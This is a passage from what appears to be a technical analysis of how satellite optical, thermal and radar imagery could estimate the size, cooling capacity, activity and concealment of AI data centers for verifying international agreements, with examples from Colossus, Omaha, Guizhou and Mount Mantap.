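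The substations allowed a more precise estimate. In July 2024 the local utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water, published a satellite image that labeled one substation as 8 MW and a planned one as 150 MW. Later images showed a third substation about as large as the second, so FAS inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW, bringing the total to 308 MW. In May 2025 the utility announced that xAI was receiving 8 MW from the first substation and 142 MW from the second. It said xAI had requested another 150 MW and that a new substation was under construction to supply it.

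FAS calls this estimate only marginally accurate because of the difference between 142 and 150 MW. That seems too harsh for an error of about 5%. The main weakness is that the estimate depended on the utility's published figure for one substation. Without it, an analyst could have seen that the two substations were the same size but not how much power either could supply. In a country that publishes no such figures, the analyst would have to use one from a similar substation elsewhere.

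Estimates based on substations also miss power that a site generates itself. At Colossus, xAI installed gas turbines, which FAS identifies by their cylindrical exhaust stacks and the square air filters next to them. According to FAS, xAI had permission for 15 temporary turbines, but pictures taken from a dedicated flight in spring 2025 showed 35. FAS thinks a satellite could have captured them too. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and in July it received approval for 15 permanent ones. A satellite image from October 19, 2025, shows 12.

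Adding turbine capacity to substation capacity can overstate a site's power, because the site may use its turbines only until the grid connection is ready, or as a backup. The combined capacity of a site's diesel generators often matches its peak power, but Epoch AI finds that it is sometimes much lower, increasingly so at the largest AI data centers. Epoch AI therefore gathers as many independent estimates as possible. It has six for OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, based on evidence such as reported capacity, cooling equipment and chips. They range from 139 to 190 MW of facility power per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

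### Whether radar could count the units

No published study appears to have estimated a data center's power from radar images. There also seems to be no published study of how chillers, cooling towers or large transformers appear in radar images. As with construction, the case for using radar is therefore mostly inference.

Resolution alone does not rule out using radar to count cooling fans. Epoch AI wants optical images of 30 cm per pixel or better to count the fans on each unit, and Umbra advertises radar images as sharp as 16 cm. At an incidence angle of 45°, the radar needs a bandwidth of about 1.3 GHz to achieve 16 cm across the track as well as along it. The image of Glasgow would have been sharp enough for chiller fans along the track, where it resolved 9 cm, but too coarse across it, where it resolved 73 cm.

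At 16 cm resolution, a chiller fan 90 cm wide is five or six resolution cells across, and speckle can easily break up a shape that small. Umbra also sells images averaged from several versions, called looks. Averaging four looks halves the speckle, but if they all come from the same data, the resolution becomes twice as coarse in both directions, leaving the fan less than three cells across. A simulation in *Notes on Synthetic Aperture Radar Image Quality* (Doerry and Bickel, 2024), a Sandia National Laboratories report, shows a single bright point emerging from speckle as the number of looks increases. Fans are harder to identify than a single point because the analyst has to recognize their pattern.

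Metal also produces glare in a radar image, because a strong reflector spills some of its echo into neighboring pixels. Doerry and Bickel give an example in which processing reduces the spill to about 1/3,000 of the peak, but even that can hide faint details. Two metal plates 1 m square that meet at a right angle and face the satellite exactly have a radar cross section (a measure of echo strength expressed as an area) of about 26,000 m². The spill next to them would be equivalent to more than 8 m², while a 16 cm patch of gravel returns about 0.003 m². Real equipment seldom faces the satellite so exactly, but a chiller yard has hundreds of metal corners, and the analyst would be looking for faint details among them. A more powerful transmitter would not help, because the spill grows along with the echo.

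Some bright spots would be artifacts of multiple reflections rather than equipment. Doerry and Bickel show a radar image of a tank that appears to have three gun barrels. The tank had only one, and the other two came from echoes that had also bounced off the ground once or twice. A smooth wall beside a row of generators might make a second, false row appear in the same way.

Doerry and Bickel list air-conditioning fans among the moving objects that smear a radar image. If the blade tips of a large cooling tower fan travel at 50 m/s, their echoes would appear up to 3 km out of place along the satellite's track, assuming the same satellite distance and speed as for the Glasgow image. The echoes would be spread over so many pixels that the blades of a running fan would probably disappear, leaving only the stationary housing visible.

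In a cooling tower, the fan housings may be enough to make out individual fans. A circular metal rim reflects most strongly at the two points where it is square to the beam, so each fan might appear as a pair of bright spots, as the rims of oil storage tanks often do. If the fans are 5.5 m across, a radar image with a resolution of 50 cm could separate the two spots. But many fan housings are made of fiberglass, which reflects microwaves much less than metal, so this would need testing.

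An analyst could estimate the number of fans on a chiller from its length instead of counting them. A chiller with 24 fans in two rows of twelve, with about 1.1 m between successive pairs, is about 13 m long. Measuring the length to within a meter would give the number of fans to within about one pair, an error of 8%. But backup generators are also long metal boxes, and analysts tell them apart from chillers in optical images by their lack of fans. At a site with 60 chillers and 40 generators of similar size, an analyst who counted them all as chillers would overestimate the cooling by two-thirds.

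Closely spaced rows of equipment could merge in a radar image. At an incidence angle of 45°, layover shifts the top of a 3 m high unit 3 m toward the satellite, which would fill a 3 m gap between it and the row in front. Gaps between neighbors along the satellite's track would remain visible because layover shifts both neighbors the same way, so an image taken from a very different direction would help separate the rows. *Spaceborne SAR Change Detection and Coherence Analysis for Maritime Port Monitoring* (2026) shows industrial objects at a port as compact bright spots with shadows beside them, at a range resolution of about 42 cm. A chiller yard would probably appear as many such spots at that resolution.

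The table shows how much these mistakes would matter for the Omaha building. Its figures are based on the assumption that cooling capacity is proportional to fan area, and they use the rough factor of five for the difference between evaporative and air cooling.

| What the analyst concludes | Cooling capacity | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Seven towers with 5.5 m fans | 210.5 MW | none |
| Six towers, with one hidden in shadow | 180 MW | −14% |
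| Eight towers, with one a false echo | 241 MW | +14% |
| Fans 1 m too wide | 294 MW | +40% |
| Fans 1 m too narrow | 141 MW | −33% |
| Air-cooled units instead of towers | about 42 MW | −80% |

Misclassifying the cooling equipment causes a much larger error than mismeasuring the fans by a meter, which in turn matters more than missing a tower. Missing a row of chillers is also a comparatively small error. If a building has six equal rows and one is invisible, the estimate falls by a sixth, which is well within the model's usual error. Epoch AI misclassified Fairwater's equipment even with optical images, and radar provides less information for identifying it. The verifier should therefore use at least one clear optical image to identify the cooling system.

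### Pylons, transformers and stacks

Radar has a better record with transmission pylons. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Learning for Oriented Power Transmission Tower Detection in High-Resolution SAR Images*, trained and tested a model on X-band images from Capella Space that contained 2,066 pylons. The model found 99.1% of the pylons in the test images, but it was given each pylon's approximate position from OpenStreetMap, a public map, which makes the task much easier than a search. The positions may not have been essential, since a standard detector without them found 97.3% of the pylons. The standard detector's average precision, a score that also penalizes false detections, was 0.908, compared with 0.906 for the model that had the positions.

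These numbers are encouraging for a verifier who wants to follow a power line to a suspected site. In farmland, Li and colleagues could even see the cables in some images taken at the right angle. But the collection averaged more than one pylon per image patch, so we can infer little from the test about how many false alarms the detector would raise over a whole province. Buildings also produce strong echoes that resemble pylons, and a data center's own pylons stand close to some very large buildings.

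A new high-voltage line shows that someone expects a large load, and its voltage limits how much power it can carry, but pylons alone do not give a power figure because the line may serve several customers. An analyst would learn more from the transformers at the end of the line. *Comparing Object Detection Models for Electrical Substation Component Mapping* (2025) used 11,085 aerial photographs with a resolution of about 60 cm to count the components of substations across the United States. No comparable work seems to exist for radar. The steel frames that make a substation stand out in a radar image would also make its transformers hard to distinguish. An analyst might do better to measure the whole substation lot, as FAS did at Colossus, provided the glare did not blur its edges.

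The rating scales that image analysts use cover cooling and electrical equipment better for visible-light images than for radar. The National Image Interpretability Rating Scale (NIIRS) grades images from 0 to 9 by what an analyst can make out in them. For visible-light images, the *Civil NIIRS Reference Guide* puts counting the large cooling towers at a power plant at level 3.3 and identifying a small transformer yard at 3.8. The radar version, which Doerry and Bickel reprint, puts detecting smokestacks at level 4 and telling a large mast antenna from a transmission tower at level 5, though the same level on the two scales does not mean the same sharpness. It lists nothing about cooling equipment or transformers, but most of its entries concern aircraft, ships and missiles, so the omission probably reflects its compilers' interests more than the limits of radar.

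Radar may be able to count turbines by their smokestacks. Each turbine at Colossus had a tall stack, and the turbines stood in neat rows. The dispute was over 35 turbines versus 15, so an analyst could have miscounted by several and still noticed the excess. For counting chiller fans, the closest comparison is perhaps Level 8 of the radar scale, detecting individual railroad ties. Ties are closer together than the fans, but they may be easier to detect because they lie in a long, regular line on plain ground, while the fans are surrounded by metal boxes.

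As with floor area, radar may be most practical for updating what an optical image has already established. In October 2025, Epoch AI recorded that two cooling towers at the Omaha campus's third building had their fans and that more were on the way. Its next entry was in May 2026, when the building was almost complete. Monthly radar images from the same angle could have shown when each remaining tower appeared, and the analyst would already have known what kind of tower to expect and how much heat it could remove.

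Omaha would also be a good place to test the method, because a permit and sharp optical images already exist. Analysts could count the towers and measure their fans in a few radar images without seeing the permit or the optical images, then do the same with the chillers at Abilene. At the $1,000 per image assumed earlier, the radar images would cost less than the analysts' time.

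## Telling whether a facility is running and how much power it draws

A site with cooling for 200 MW may be drawing only 20 MW because the operator is still installing chips or waiting for the utility to finish a substation. Counting equipment does not reveal power draw, which can change within seconds, whereas capacity grows over months as crews add equipment. To tell whether a site is running, an analyst therefore has to look for side effects such as spinning fans, heat and vibration. Analysts have looked for spinning fans and heat in optical and thermal images of real data centers. Radar could in principle measure vibration, but so far researchers have tested this only on other objects, such as a van and a footbridge.

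### Colored fans

In satellite images of Meta's data center at Eagle Mountain, Utah, many of the cooling fans have colored smudges. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* calls these motion artifacts and treats them as strong evidence that two of the buildings are operational. It also mentions cars parked at the entrances. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* applies the same reasoning to a Chinese site in Inner Mongolia. In August 2026 it judged Building 5 operational because the structure was complete and some of the cooling tower fans had colored artifacts.

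The colors most likely appear because many satellite cameras have a separate row of detectors for each color. As the satellite moves, the rows pass over the same spot a fraction of a second apart. When software combines the red, green and blue images, a moving object is in a slightly different place in each, which leaves colored fringes around it. If the tip of a fan blade travels at 50 m/s and the delay between two colors is 10 milliseconds, the tip moves half a meter, or almost two pixels at 30 cm resolution.

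This is good evidence that a fan was turning, although wind can also turn an idle one. It is much weaker evidence of how heavily the site was loaded. A fan's power draw rises with roughly the cube of its speed, so two fans at half speed move as much air as one at full speed using about a quarter of the electricity. An operator with variable-speed fans therefore has a good reason to run all of them slowly even when the load is low, while one with single-speed fans would switch some off. The artifacts on "some" fans at Horinger are compatible with almost any load above zero.

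Parked cars are weaker evidence that a facility is running, because the people who install servers park there too. Radar could count cars on a cloudy day, but it has no equivalent of the colored fringes in an optical image.

### Heat from orbit

Thermal images are a more direct sign of operation, because equipment warms up when it is in use. The British company SatVu sells thermal images with a resolution of 3.5 m, which is fine enough to separate large pieces of equipment but too coarse to separate the individual fans on a chiller. SatVu (2025) released an image of a large bitcoin-mining center in Rockdale, Texas, in which the rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards have distinct heat signatures. The company says these signatures show which parts of the site were active and which were dormant.

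SatVu described the image as near-real-time, but it was probably about two years old. The company's only satellite before 2026, HotSat-1, worked from June to December 2023, according to ESA's *About HotSat-1*. The announcement includes no estimate of the site's power draw. A dormant section could be unfinished, broken or switched off for the afternoon, since Texas bitcoin miners often shut down machines when electricity is expensive.

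SatVu's newer satellite HotSat-2 launched on March 30, 2026, and the World Meteorological Organization's record *HOTSAT-2* lists it as operational. According to SatNews, it began commercial service on June 29 and can also record thermal video for up to a minute. SatNews' *SatVu Releases HotSat-3 First Light Images as Thermal Demand Rises* (2026) reports that a third satellite has since returned its first images.

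SatVu's first published HotSat-2 images were of energy sites. One showed a Cuban refinery two days before the government announced its first products from domestic crude, according to SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026). SatVu hopes to detect data centers starting up in the same way. Thomas Cobti, a vice president at the company, told the space news outlet Payload that its images can show when a data center turns on its air conditioning or when a substation starts to give off heat. HotSat-2 has also photographed a data center in Abilene, Texas, and the image appears in *SatVu*, a catalog page from the satellite image reseller UP42.

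SatVu's satellite can measure ground temperature at night but not through thick cloud, although SatVu advertises monitoring that "works 24/7, regardless of weather" in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026). The satellite records infrared wavelengths between 3.7 and 4.95 micrometers. Cloud droplets are typically 10 to 20 micrometers across, and droplets of that size absorb and scatter the infrared from the ground, so the sensor measures the temperature of the cloud instead.

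UP42 supplies a cloud mask with each image and lets customers set a maximum cloud cover, of 25% or higher, on standard orders. They can't set one on high-priority orders, so a verifier who needs an image quickly might pay for one obscured by cloud.

Night images should be easier to interpret than daytime ones, because the sun heats roofs whether or not anything is running inside. HotSat-2 also uses a narrower band by day, starting at 4.325 micrometers, presumably to keep out reflected sunlight. Its orbit crosses the equator at noon, which implies another pass around midnight.

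Adding up the heat in a thermal image would not show how many megawatts a facility draws, because cooling equipment gets rid of heat mainly by warming or moistening air, and the sensor mostly measures the temperature of solid surfaces. Each fan on Google's cooling towers in Omaha can remove about 15 MW through an opening of 24 m². At ordinary temperatures, a surface radiates about 6 W more per square meter for every °C it warms. If the fan and its housing were 10 °C warmer than their surroundings, they would radiate about 1.4 kW more, or about a ten-thousandth of that 15 MW.

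Transformers might be more useful. They turn a small share of the power passing through them into heat. The heat from the windings grows with the square of the current, so at half load they produce a quarter as much as at full load. An analyst who knew the transformer type and the weather could perhaps estimate the load from the temperature of the casing. The oil inside takes hours to warm up, so the estimate would be an average over the past few hours. No one seems to have published a calibration of this method from orbit.

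### How radar measures a vibration

Machinery shakes whatever it is bolted to, and radar is unusually sensitive to such movements. The measurement relies on the same effect that makes a moving truck appear far from its road. Vattulainen and colleagues give the shift along the satellite's track as

x = −vR / V

where v is the object's speed along the line of sight, R its distance from the satellite and V the satellite's speed. The minus sign gives only the direction. At a distance of 700 km and a satellite speed of 7.5 km/s, R/V is 93 seconds, so the object appears displaced by as far as it would travel in 93 seconds. A speed of 1 cm/s shifts it by 0.93 m.

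A vibrating object moves back and forth many times while the satellite collects echoes. In the image, a strong vibration appears as a row of ghost copies of the object on both sides of its true position. These ghosts show that something is moving, but the motion is hard to reconstruct from them.

To recover the motion, the researchers divide the recording into short overlapping stretches called sub-apertures and make an image from each, a bit like the frames of a video. The object shifts one way in frames where it is approaching and the other way where it is receding. Software tracks a bright spot from frame to frame, converts each shift into a speed with the formula above, and then calculates which frequencies the motion contains. This is called micro-Doppler measurement.

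Splitting the radar recording into shorter windows lowers the resolution of each frame, so a frame made from a tenth of the recording is ten times coarser along the satellite's track. Longer windows give sharper frames, but if the object reverses direction within a window, the movements partly cancel and the frame blurs. Overlapping the windows gives more frames per second but doesn't make them sharper.

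The method also needs the original image with its phase intact, so a verifier would have to order that product. Averaged images would make it easier to count chillers, but they are useless for this method because averaging mixes together different moments.

### A reflector on a shaker, then a bridge

Vattulainen and colleagues tested the method under nearly ideal conditions. They used a machine to move a corner reflector up and down in open grassy areas in Glasgow and Trento, Italy, and Umbra satellites imaged it nine times. The reflector vibrated at about 1 to 4 Hz, with a typical (root-mean-square) displacement along the line of sight from 0.10 to 10.43 mm.

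The radar identified the dominant frequency in all nine tests, even though the target moved by only a tenth of a millimeter. In the slowest test, the reflector's speed peaked at 1.42 mm/s, which would shift its position in the image by about 13 cm, while the frames resolved only 2 or 3 m. The radar's speed estimates were much less accurate, with typical errors of about a fifth to two-thirds of the peak speed. When the reflector vibrated at 2 and 4 Hz together, the radar found both frequencies but also a false one at 5 Hz, about as strong as the real one at 2 Hz.

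For each test, the researchers tried many window lengths, overlaps and patch sizes, and kept the combination that best matched a sensor on the shaker. They report that a small range of settings gave similar quality, so the results probably don't depend on a lucky choice. But a verifier would have no sensor on the ground, and would have to choose the settings in advance or guess which of several spectra to believe.

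The next test was on a real structure, a 128 m suspension footbridge in Glasgow. *Monitoring Bridge Vibrations via Spaceborne SAR Micro-Doppler* (Lotti, Vattulainen and colleagues, 2026) used two Umbra images of the bridge, taken on May 16 and May 20, 2024. The researchers added no reflectors to the bridge but put accelerometers on the deck to record its true motion.

The radar recorded the deck's motion poorly because its error was about 1 mm/s and the deck's speed peaked at only 1 to 2 mm/s. But in both images it measured the dominant frequency to within 0.1 Hz of the true value. In the longer image it measured 1.59 Hz, and the accelerometers measured 1.58 Hz. Weaker vibrations were mostly lost in the noise. Lotti and colleagues also cite an earlier bridge test that used a different method and had an error of 0.04 Hz.

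The river added noise by reflecting a second image of the deck that partly overlapped the real one. Lotti and colleagues expect more trouble of this kind in dense urban areas, where the software can confuse reflectors that are close together.

### The van and the ship

Most machinery vibrates much faster than the bridge swayed. The best evidence on machinery comes from Clemente and colleagues, who measured the phase of the brightest pixels in each frame instead of tracking their position. One target was the parked van in the Umbra image of Glasgow. Its four-cylinder engine was idling at about 870 revolutions per minute, and an accelerometer on the hood recorded vibrations at 29, 58 and 87 Hz. The lowest is the rate at which the engine fires, and the others are multiples of it. The radar detected only the strongest vibration, at 87 Hz. The researchers think the other two did not reach the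 parts of the van visible to the radar.

The other target was a ship in Galway Bay, Ireland. Its two six-cylinder diesel engines were running at 720 revolutions per minute, which means 36 firings a second, and the radar found a clear peak at 36 Hz. *Listening to motion from space*, from the European Space Agency, which helped fund the research, concludes that the method can characterize targets on land and at sea "reliably", but one van and one ship are limited evidence for such a broad claim.

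The settings published for the van raise a further problem. Each window lasted 0.4167 seconds, long enough for 36 cycles of an 87 Hz vibration. Averaging a steady vibration of frequency f over a window of length T leaves only the fraction

|sin(πfT) / (πfT)|

of its original size, which here is 0.6%. A faint peak could still survive, because the averaging also weakens noise at the same frequency. But the window is far longer than Lotti and colleagues would allow, since they state that it has to be shorter than one period of the main vibration.

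The other settings are inconsistent with one another. A series of frames can unambiguously capture frequencies only up to half its frame rate. Windows of 0.4167 seconds with 90% overlap start every 0.04167 seconds, which gives 24 frames a second and a limit of 12 Hz, so a vibration at 87 Hz would show up falsely at 9 Hz. The paper also gives the sampling rate as 120 Hz, for a limit of 60 Hz. Only the listed number of windows, 3,938 in 16.4 seconds, is compatible with a reading of 87 Hz, because it implies about 240 frames a second and a limit of 120 Hz.

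A misplaced decimal point might explain much of this. If the windows lasted 0.04167 seconds, a 90% overlap would give 240 frames a second and very nearly the stated number of windows. The 120 Hz would then be the highest measurable frequency, mislabeled as the sampling rate. The ship's settings have a similar factor of two, since 218 windows in 1.09 seconds is 200 a second, but the stated rate is 100 Hz. This is a guess, and it doesn't fully resolve the problem, because the shorter window would still cover 3.6 cycles of the vibration and leave about 8% of it.

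Even so, the van result is probably not a coincidence. A random peak between 0 and 120 Hz would fall within 1 Hz of one of the van's three known frequencies only about 5% of the time, and the ship's peak also matched its engines. The chance of a false match would be higher if the researchers tried many settings or pixels first. The test would be worth repeating with consistent settings, chosen before anyone looks at the accelerometer data.

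### Why a row of fans is harder

No published study appears to have used satellite radar to measure vibrations at a data center. Data center fans stand close together, which is the most basic of several important differences between them and the test targets.

If a window can last no longer than one cycle of a vibration of frequency f, the azimuth resolution can be no finer than λRf/2V. The table uses a wavelength of 3.12 cm and the same distance and satellite speed as before. The cooling tower fan's rate of 2.9 turns a second is based on an assumed diameter of 5.5 m and an assumed blade-tip speed of 50 m/s. The chiller fan's rate of 15 turns a second is itself an assumption.

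| Source of vibration | Frequency | Longest window | Finest resolution along the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Footbridge | 1.6 Hz | 0.63 s | 2.3 m |
| Large cooling tower fan | 2.9 Hz | 0.34 s | 4.2 m |
| Chiller fan | 15 Hz | 0.067 s | 22 m |
| Ship's engines | 36 Hz | 0.028 s | 52 m |
| Van's engine | 87 Hz | 0.011 s | 127 m |

The radar could only just separate large cooling tower fans from each other. Chiller fans would be much harder to separate, because the resolution along the satellite's track is 22 m, which is longer than a whole chiller with 24 fans. If a row of chillers ran along the track, the echoes from dozens of fans would merge. A row running across the track would be easier, because a shorter window does not affect the resolution in that direction.

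A ship on open water is an easier target because there is little nearby whose radar signal could merge with the ship's. The van result is more relevant to data centers because the van stood in a city, but it was a single vibrating object among mostly stationary ones.

Stationary metal can also look like it is vibrating. When two reflectors share a resolution cell, their echoes drift in and out of step as the satellite moves, so the combined phase can oscillate even if neither reflector moves. The frequency depends on their separation along the satellite's track. Two metal posts 5 m apart would produce a false vibration at about 3.4 Hz, close to the speed of a large fan, and chiller yards are full of evenly spaced metal parts. An analyst could test for this by taking another image from a different direction, which would change the frequency of a false vibration but not a real one.

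The vibrations may also be too small to detect. If a fan housing shakes at a typical speed of 3 mm/s along the line of sight, its displacement at 2.9 Hz is 0.16 mm, within the range Vattulainen and colleagues tested. At 15 Hz it is only 0.03 mm, about a third of the smallest displacement they confirmed, and a corner reflector gives a far cleaner echo than a fan housing, especially a fiberglass one.

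Variable fan speeds would complicate the spectrum further. If one controller ran all the fans at the same speed, their vibrations might add up to a single clear peak, but fans running at different speeds would produce many small peaks, some of them drifting during the pass. The radar produced a false peak when only two real frequencies were present, so an analyst should be wary of interpreting a spectrum with dozens of them.

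Large cooling towers therefore look like the best place to start. An operator could log the speed of every fan while a satellite passed overhead, then switch the fans off for another pass, and researchers could check whether the peaks disappeared. Backup generators would be another good target because they are stationary diesel engines, much like what researchers have already measured. A vibrating generator would show that the site was making its own power at that moment, though perhaps only for a routine test.

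Radar might offer a simpler sign that doesn't require measuring vibration. Fan blades should vanish from the image only when they spin, so the inside of a large fan ring could look different when the fan is off. It is unknown whether the difference would stand out from the speckle, and fiberglass blades would make it fainter.

### From fan speed to megawatts

Even an exact fan speed would not give the power draw, because fans respond to the weather as well as to the computers. Consider a simple cooler that blows outdoor air over hot coils. The heat it removes is roughly proportional to

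n (T_coil − T_outdoor)

where n is the fan speed. Suppose that the coils are at 45 °C and the fans have to run at full speed to remove the heat of a full computing load on a 35 °C day. The temperature difference is then 10 °C. On a 5 °C day it is 40 °C, so a quarter of the fan speed removes the same heat. But a quarter of full speed is also what the site would need on the 35 °C day if its computers were running at a quarter of their capacity. The same fan speed could therefore mean 100 MW in winter or 25 MW in summer.

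In real systems, a cooling tower's performance depends on humidity as well as temperature, because it works by evaporation. A chiller's compressors can work harder while its fans stay at the same speed, and some sites bypass the compressors in cold weather.

A verifier could avoid part of the problem by comparing days with similar weather. If a site's fans ran half as fast as they had on an earlier, equally warm and humid day, the load had probably fallen by about half, provided that the operator had not changed the cooling settings or brought more units into use. To estimate the power draw itself, the verifier would need a known value for at least one day, such as the figure that the Memphis utility published for Colossus. An operator willing to share that figure could also share meter readings for every other day, and the verifier would then use the satellite data to check them.

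## Roofs, underground sites and concealment

Satellite estimates of a data center's size, capacity and activity depend on what is visible from outside. An operator could hide the equipment under a roof or inside a mountain. Radar passes through cloud, but a thin sheet of metal stops it almost completely.

### Why radar stops at a metal roof

Metal contains electrons that are free to move. The electric field of an incoming radar wave drives them back and forth, and this current emits its own waves. These waves cancel the incoming wave inside the metal and form the reflection outside it. A clean aluminum sheet reflects about 99.97% of the power at 9.6 GHz, the frequency of the Umbra image of Glasgow.

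The small remainder fades quickly. The skin depth δ is the depth at which the wave's electric field has fallen to 1/e, or 37%, of its strength just under the surface. For a good conductor it is

δ = √(ρ / (π f μ))

where ρ is the electrical resistivity of the metal, f the frequency and μ the magnetic permeability. For aluminum, ρ is 2.65 × 10⁻⁸ ohm-meters and μ is practically the same as in empty space, 4π × 10⁻⁷ henries per meter. At 9.6 GHz this gives

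δ = √(2.65 × 10⁻⁸ / (π × 9.6 × 10⁹ × 4π × 10⁻⁷)) ≈ 8.4 × 10⁻⁷ m

or 0.84 micrometers. A roofing sheet half a millimeter thick is about 600 skin depths, and even kitchen foil is nearly 20. Steel is more common on large roofs, and its skin depth at this frequency is no more than about 2 micrometers.

A longer wavelength hardly helps. NISAR's L-band radar has a wavelength of about 24 cm, but its skin depth in aluminum is still only 2.3 micrometers. For the skin depth to match the half-millimeter sheet, the frequency would have to drop to about 27 kHz. The wavelength would then be 11 km, which is far too long to image a building.

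Materials that conduct poorly need a different formula:

δ = λ√ε′ / (π ε″)

Here λ is the wavelength in air, ε′ describes how much the material slows the wave, and ε″ describes how much it absorbs the wave. The table uses the International Telecommunication Union's standard values for concrete. The figures for soil and sand are rougher because a little water or salt changes them a lot.

| Material | Skin depth at 3.1 cm (X-band) | Skin depth at 24 cm (L-band) |
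|---|---|---|
| Aluminum | 0.84 micrometers | 2.3 micrometers |
| Moist soil | about 1 cm | about 15 cm |
| Concrete | about 4.5 cm | about 22 cm |
| Very dry sand | about 80 cm | about 6 m |

A radar signal has to cross the material twice, going in and coming out. From under 20 cm of concrete, an X-band echo would return with about a fifty-millionth of its power, not counting reflections at the surfaces. An L-band echo would keep 2 or 3%, but concrete roofs contain steel bars, many data halls have a steel deck overhead, and an L-band image from orbit is too coarse to distinguish individual racks.

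Dry sand is the main exception. In 1981 an L-band radar on the space shuttle revealed old river channels under a meter or more of sand in the Sahara. Smoke, snow and vegetation can also be fairly transparent in the right radar band, as the think tank CSIS explains in *Applications of Synthetic Aperture Radar Satellites to Environmental Monitoring*. None of these materials is suitable as a data center roof.

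### The "see-through" buildings of 2020

In December 2020 the American company Capella Space released radar images of several cities at 50 cm resolution, and some news outlets reported that its satellite could see indoors. Robitzski wrote in *A New Satellite Can Peer Inside Buildings, Day or Night*, published on the technology site Futurism, that readers could "see inside individual rooms".

In Capella Space's radar image of central Tokyo, the skyscrapers look transparent, with other buildings visible through them. The company responded within days with *No, SAR Can't See Through Buildings* (2020), which attributes the effect to layover. The upper floors of a tower appear on top of the lower buildings in front of it, so the viewer sees the outsides of both at once.

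Futurism's revised article, *A New Satellite Can Peer Inside Some Buildings, Day or Night*, limits the claim to lightweight structures and says that skyscrapers look transparent because of a distortion. It keeps an example from Capella's chief executive, Payam Banazadeh, in which a radar image clearly showed aircraft under an airport canopy. The technology site Input went further, with a correction stating that the satellite cannot see into buildings at all. IFLScience reported a different account from Capella, that the waves can pass through walls but are too weak to image anything behind them.

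These statements seem to conflict mostly because they concern different materials. A thin fabric canopy lets most of an X-band wave through, a concrete wall very little, and a metal roof almost nothing.

A few data centers might fall on the canopy side of that line. Part of Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio consists of weatherproof tents, according to Epoch AI's notes, quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. If the fabric and insulation contain no metal layer, an X-band radar might receive echoes from the racks inside, though adding a layer of foil would prevent this. The echoes would probably be jumbled because the waves would bounce between the metal cabinets many times. No published study appears to have tried to detect racks this way.

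### Data centers inside mountains

The Chinese internet company Tencent has operated a data center partly inside a hill in Guizhou since 2018. Chinese state media have publicized the site repeatedly. While it was under construction, Deng, in *Tencent builds giant bomb shelter in remote Chinese province Guizhou*, described five entrances in the side of a 100 m hill, each about 15 m high and divided into two floors. The campus covers about 470,000 m², of which a little over 30,000 m² is in the tunnels, according to Xinhua's *China turns ancient caves into big data treasury* (2023). The tunnels have room for about 50,000 servers, a sixth of the campus's capacity of 300,000.

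Radar could not detect the servers in Guizhou's cave data centers, which lie under tens of meters of rock, sometimes more than 100 m. Even on the very generous assumption that 50 m of that rock were as transparent as dry sand in the L-band, the echo would return with only about three parts in a quadrillion of its power.

Building and running such a site would still leave signs outside, though, starting with the excavated rock. If the 30,000 m² is spread over two floors in tunnels 15 m high, workers had to remove about 225,000 m³. Rock takes up perhaps 50% more space once broken, so a heap 10 m high would cover more than three hectares, and moving it would take over 20,000 truck trips at 15 m³ a load. Radar should be able to detect a growing heap through Guizhou's winter cloud, and coherent change detection might pick up the haul road. But contractors often crush excavated rock for concrete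 or use it to level a site, and a road or railway tunnel produces just as much. At Kumchang-ri, American analysts saw large-scale tunneling and guessed wrong about its purpose.

After construction, a data center still needs to bring in power and remove heat. Removing 50 MW of heat with air that warms by 10 °C takes about 4,100 m³ of air a second. If the air moves at 5 m/s, the openings must total more than 800 m², about the size of two basketball courts. Cooling towers would need less space, but they would stand outside. Radar could image large vents or towers, and analysts could use a thermal satellite to look for warm surfaces around them on a clear night. Daily traffic is a poorer clue because a finished data center needs few staff.

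Guizhou may soon have many more such sites. The provincial government is surveying its hills for suitable locations, according to *数据安全，贵州给你百年承诺* (2026), a promotional article in Guizhou Daily. The province has about 230 old bunkers from a Cold War program that moved industry inland, and about 150 of them are reusable. Converting ten by 2030 would make room for 200,000 standard racks and 400,000 servers. China defines a standard rack as 2.5 kW, so the converted sites would average about 50 MW of IT power each.

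The newspaper gives protection, rather than concealment, as the reason. It points to an outage at Amazon's data centers in the Middle East in March 2026 and argues that air conditioners, generators and turbines standing in the open are vulnerable. A cover that protects equipment also conceals it, so a verifier would face the same problem the Soviet Union did with the shelters over Minuteman silos. Reusing a bunker would also leave much less freshly dug rock outside than digging a new one.

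### What radar measured above a nuclear test

Radar has measured an underground event from the movement of the surface above it, without seeing underground. On September 3, 2017, North Korea exploded its most powerful nuclear device inside Mount Mantap. In *The rise, collapse, and compaction of Mt. Mantap*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2018) compared TerraSAR-X spotlight images from before and after the test to measure how the surface had moved.

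The explosion had disturbed the slopes too much for ordinary interferometry, so the researchers matched patches of brightness between the images and measured how far each patch had shifted. This method can detect shifts of about a tenth of the resolution, or roughly 5 cm along the line of sight and 11 cm along the satellite's direction of travel. They calculated the movement in three dimensions by combining images from four tracks that viewed the mountain from different directions.

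The top of the mountain had spread outward by up to 3.5 m and its center had sunk by about 0.5 m. Wang and colleagues modeled this movement and placed the explosion about 450 m below the summit, give or take 100 m. They combined that depth with earthquake records to estimate a yield of 191 kilotons, with a range of 120 to 304.

An explosion of 191 kilotons releases about 8 × 10¹⁴ joules, which a 100 MW data center consumes in about three months. The bomb broke the rock because it released that energy almost instantly. A data center gradually turns the energy into heat that the cooling system carries away, so the surface should not move by anything like a meter.

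Digging the hall could cause some ground movement. Banazadeh told Futurism that radar can track how far the ground above a tunnel sinks, and this works well for subway tunnels in soft soil. Strong rock moves much less. In a simple elastic calculation, the wall of a tunnel 15 m wide and 50 m down in solid limestone would move less than a millimeter, and the surface would move even less. Heat from the servers would expand the surrounding rock, but warming a 10 m layer by 10 °C would thicken it by only about 0.8 mm. Both effects are near or below InSAR's measurement limit, and the trees on a Guizhou hillside would disrupt most of the phase comparison.

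### Small sites and converted buildings

A violator could also use ordinary-looking buildings, which would be easier than building inside a mountain. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, calculate that 5,000 H100 chips need about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. They think a state that already had the chips could probably hide a cluster of that size, but that 100,000 chips in one place would be "likely detectable".

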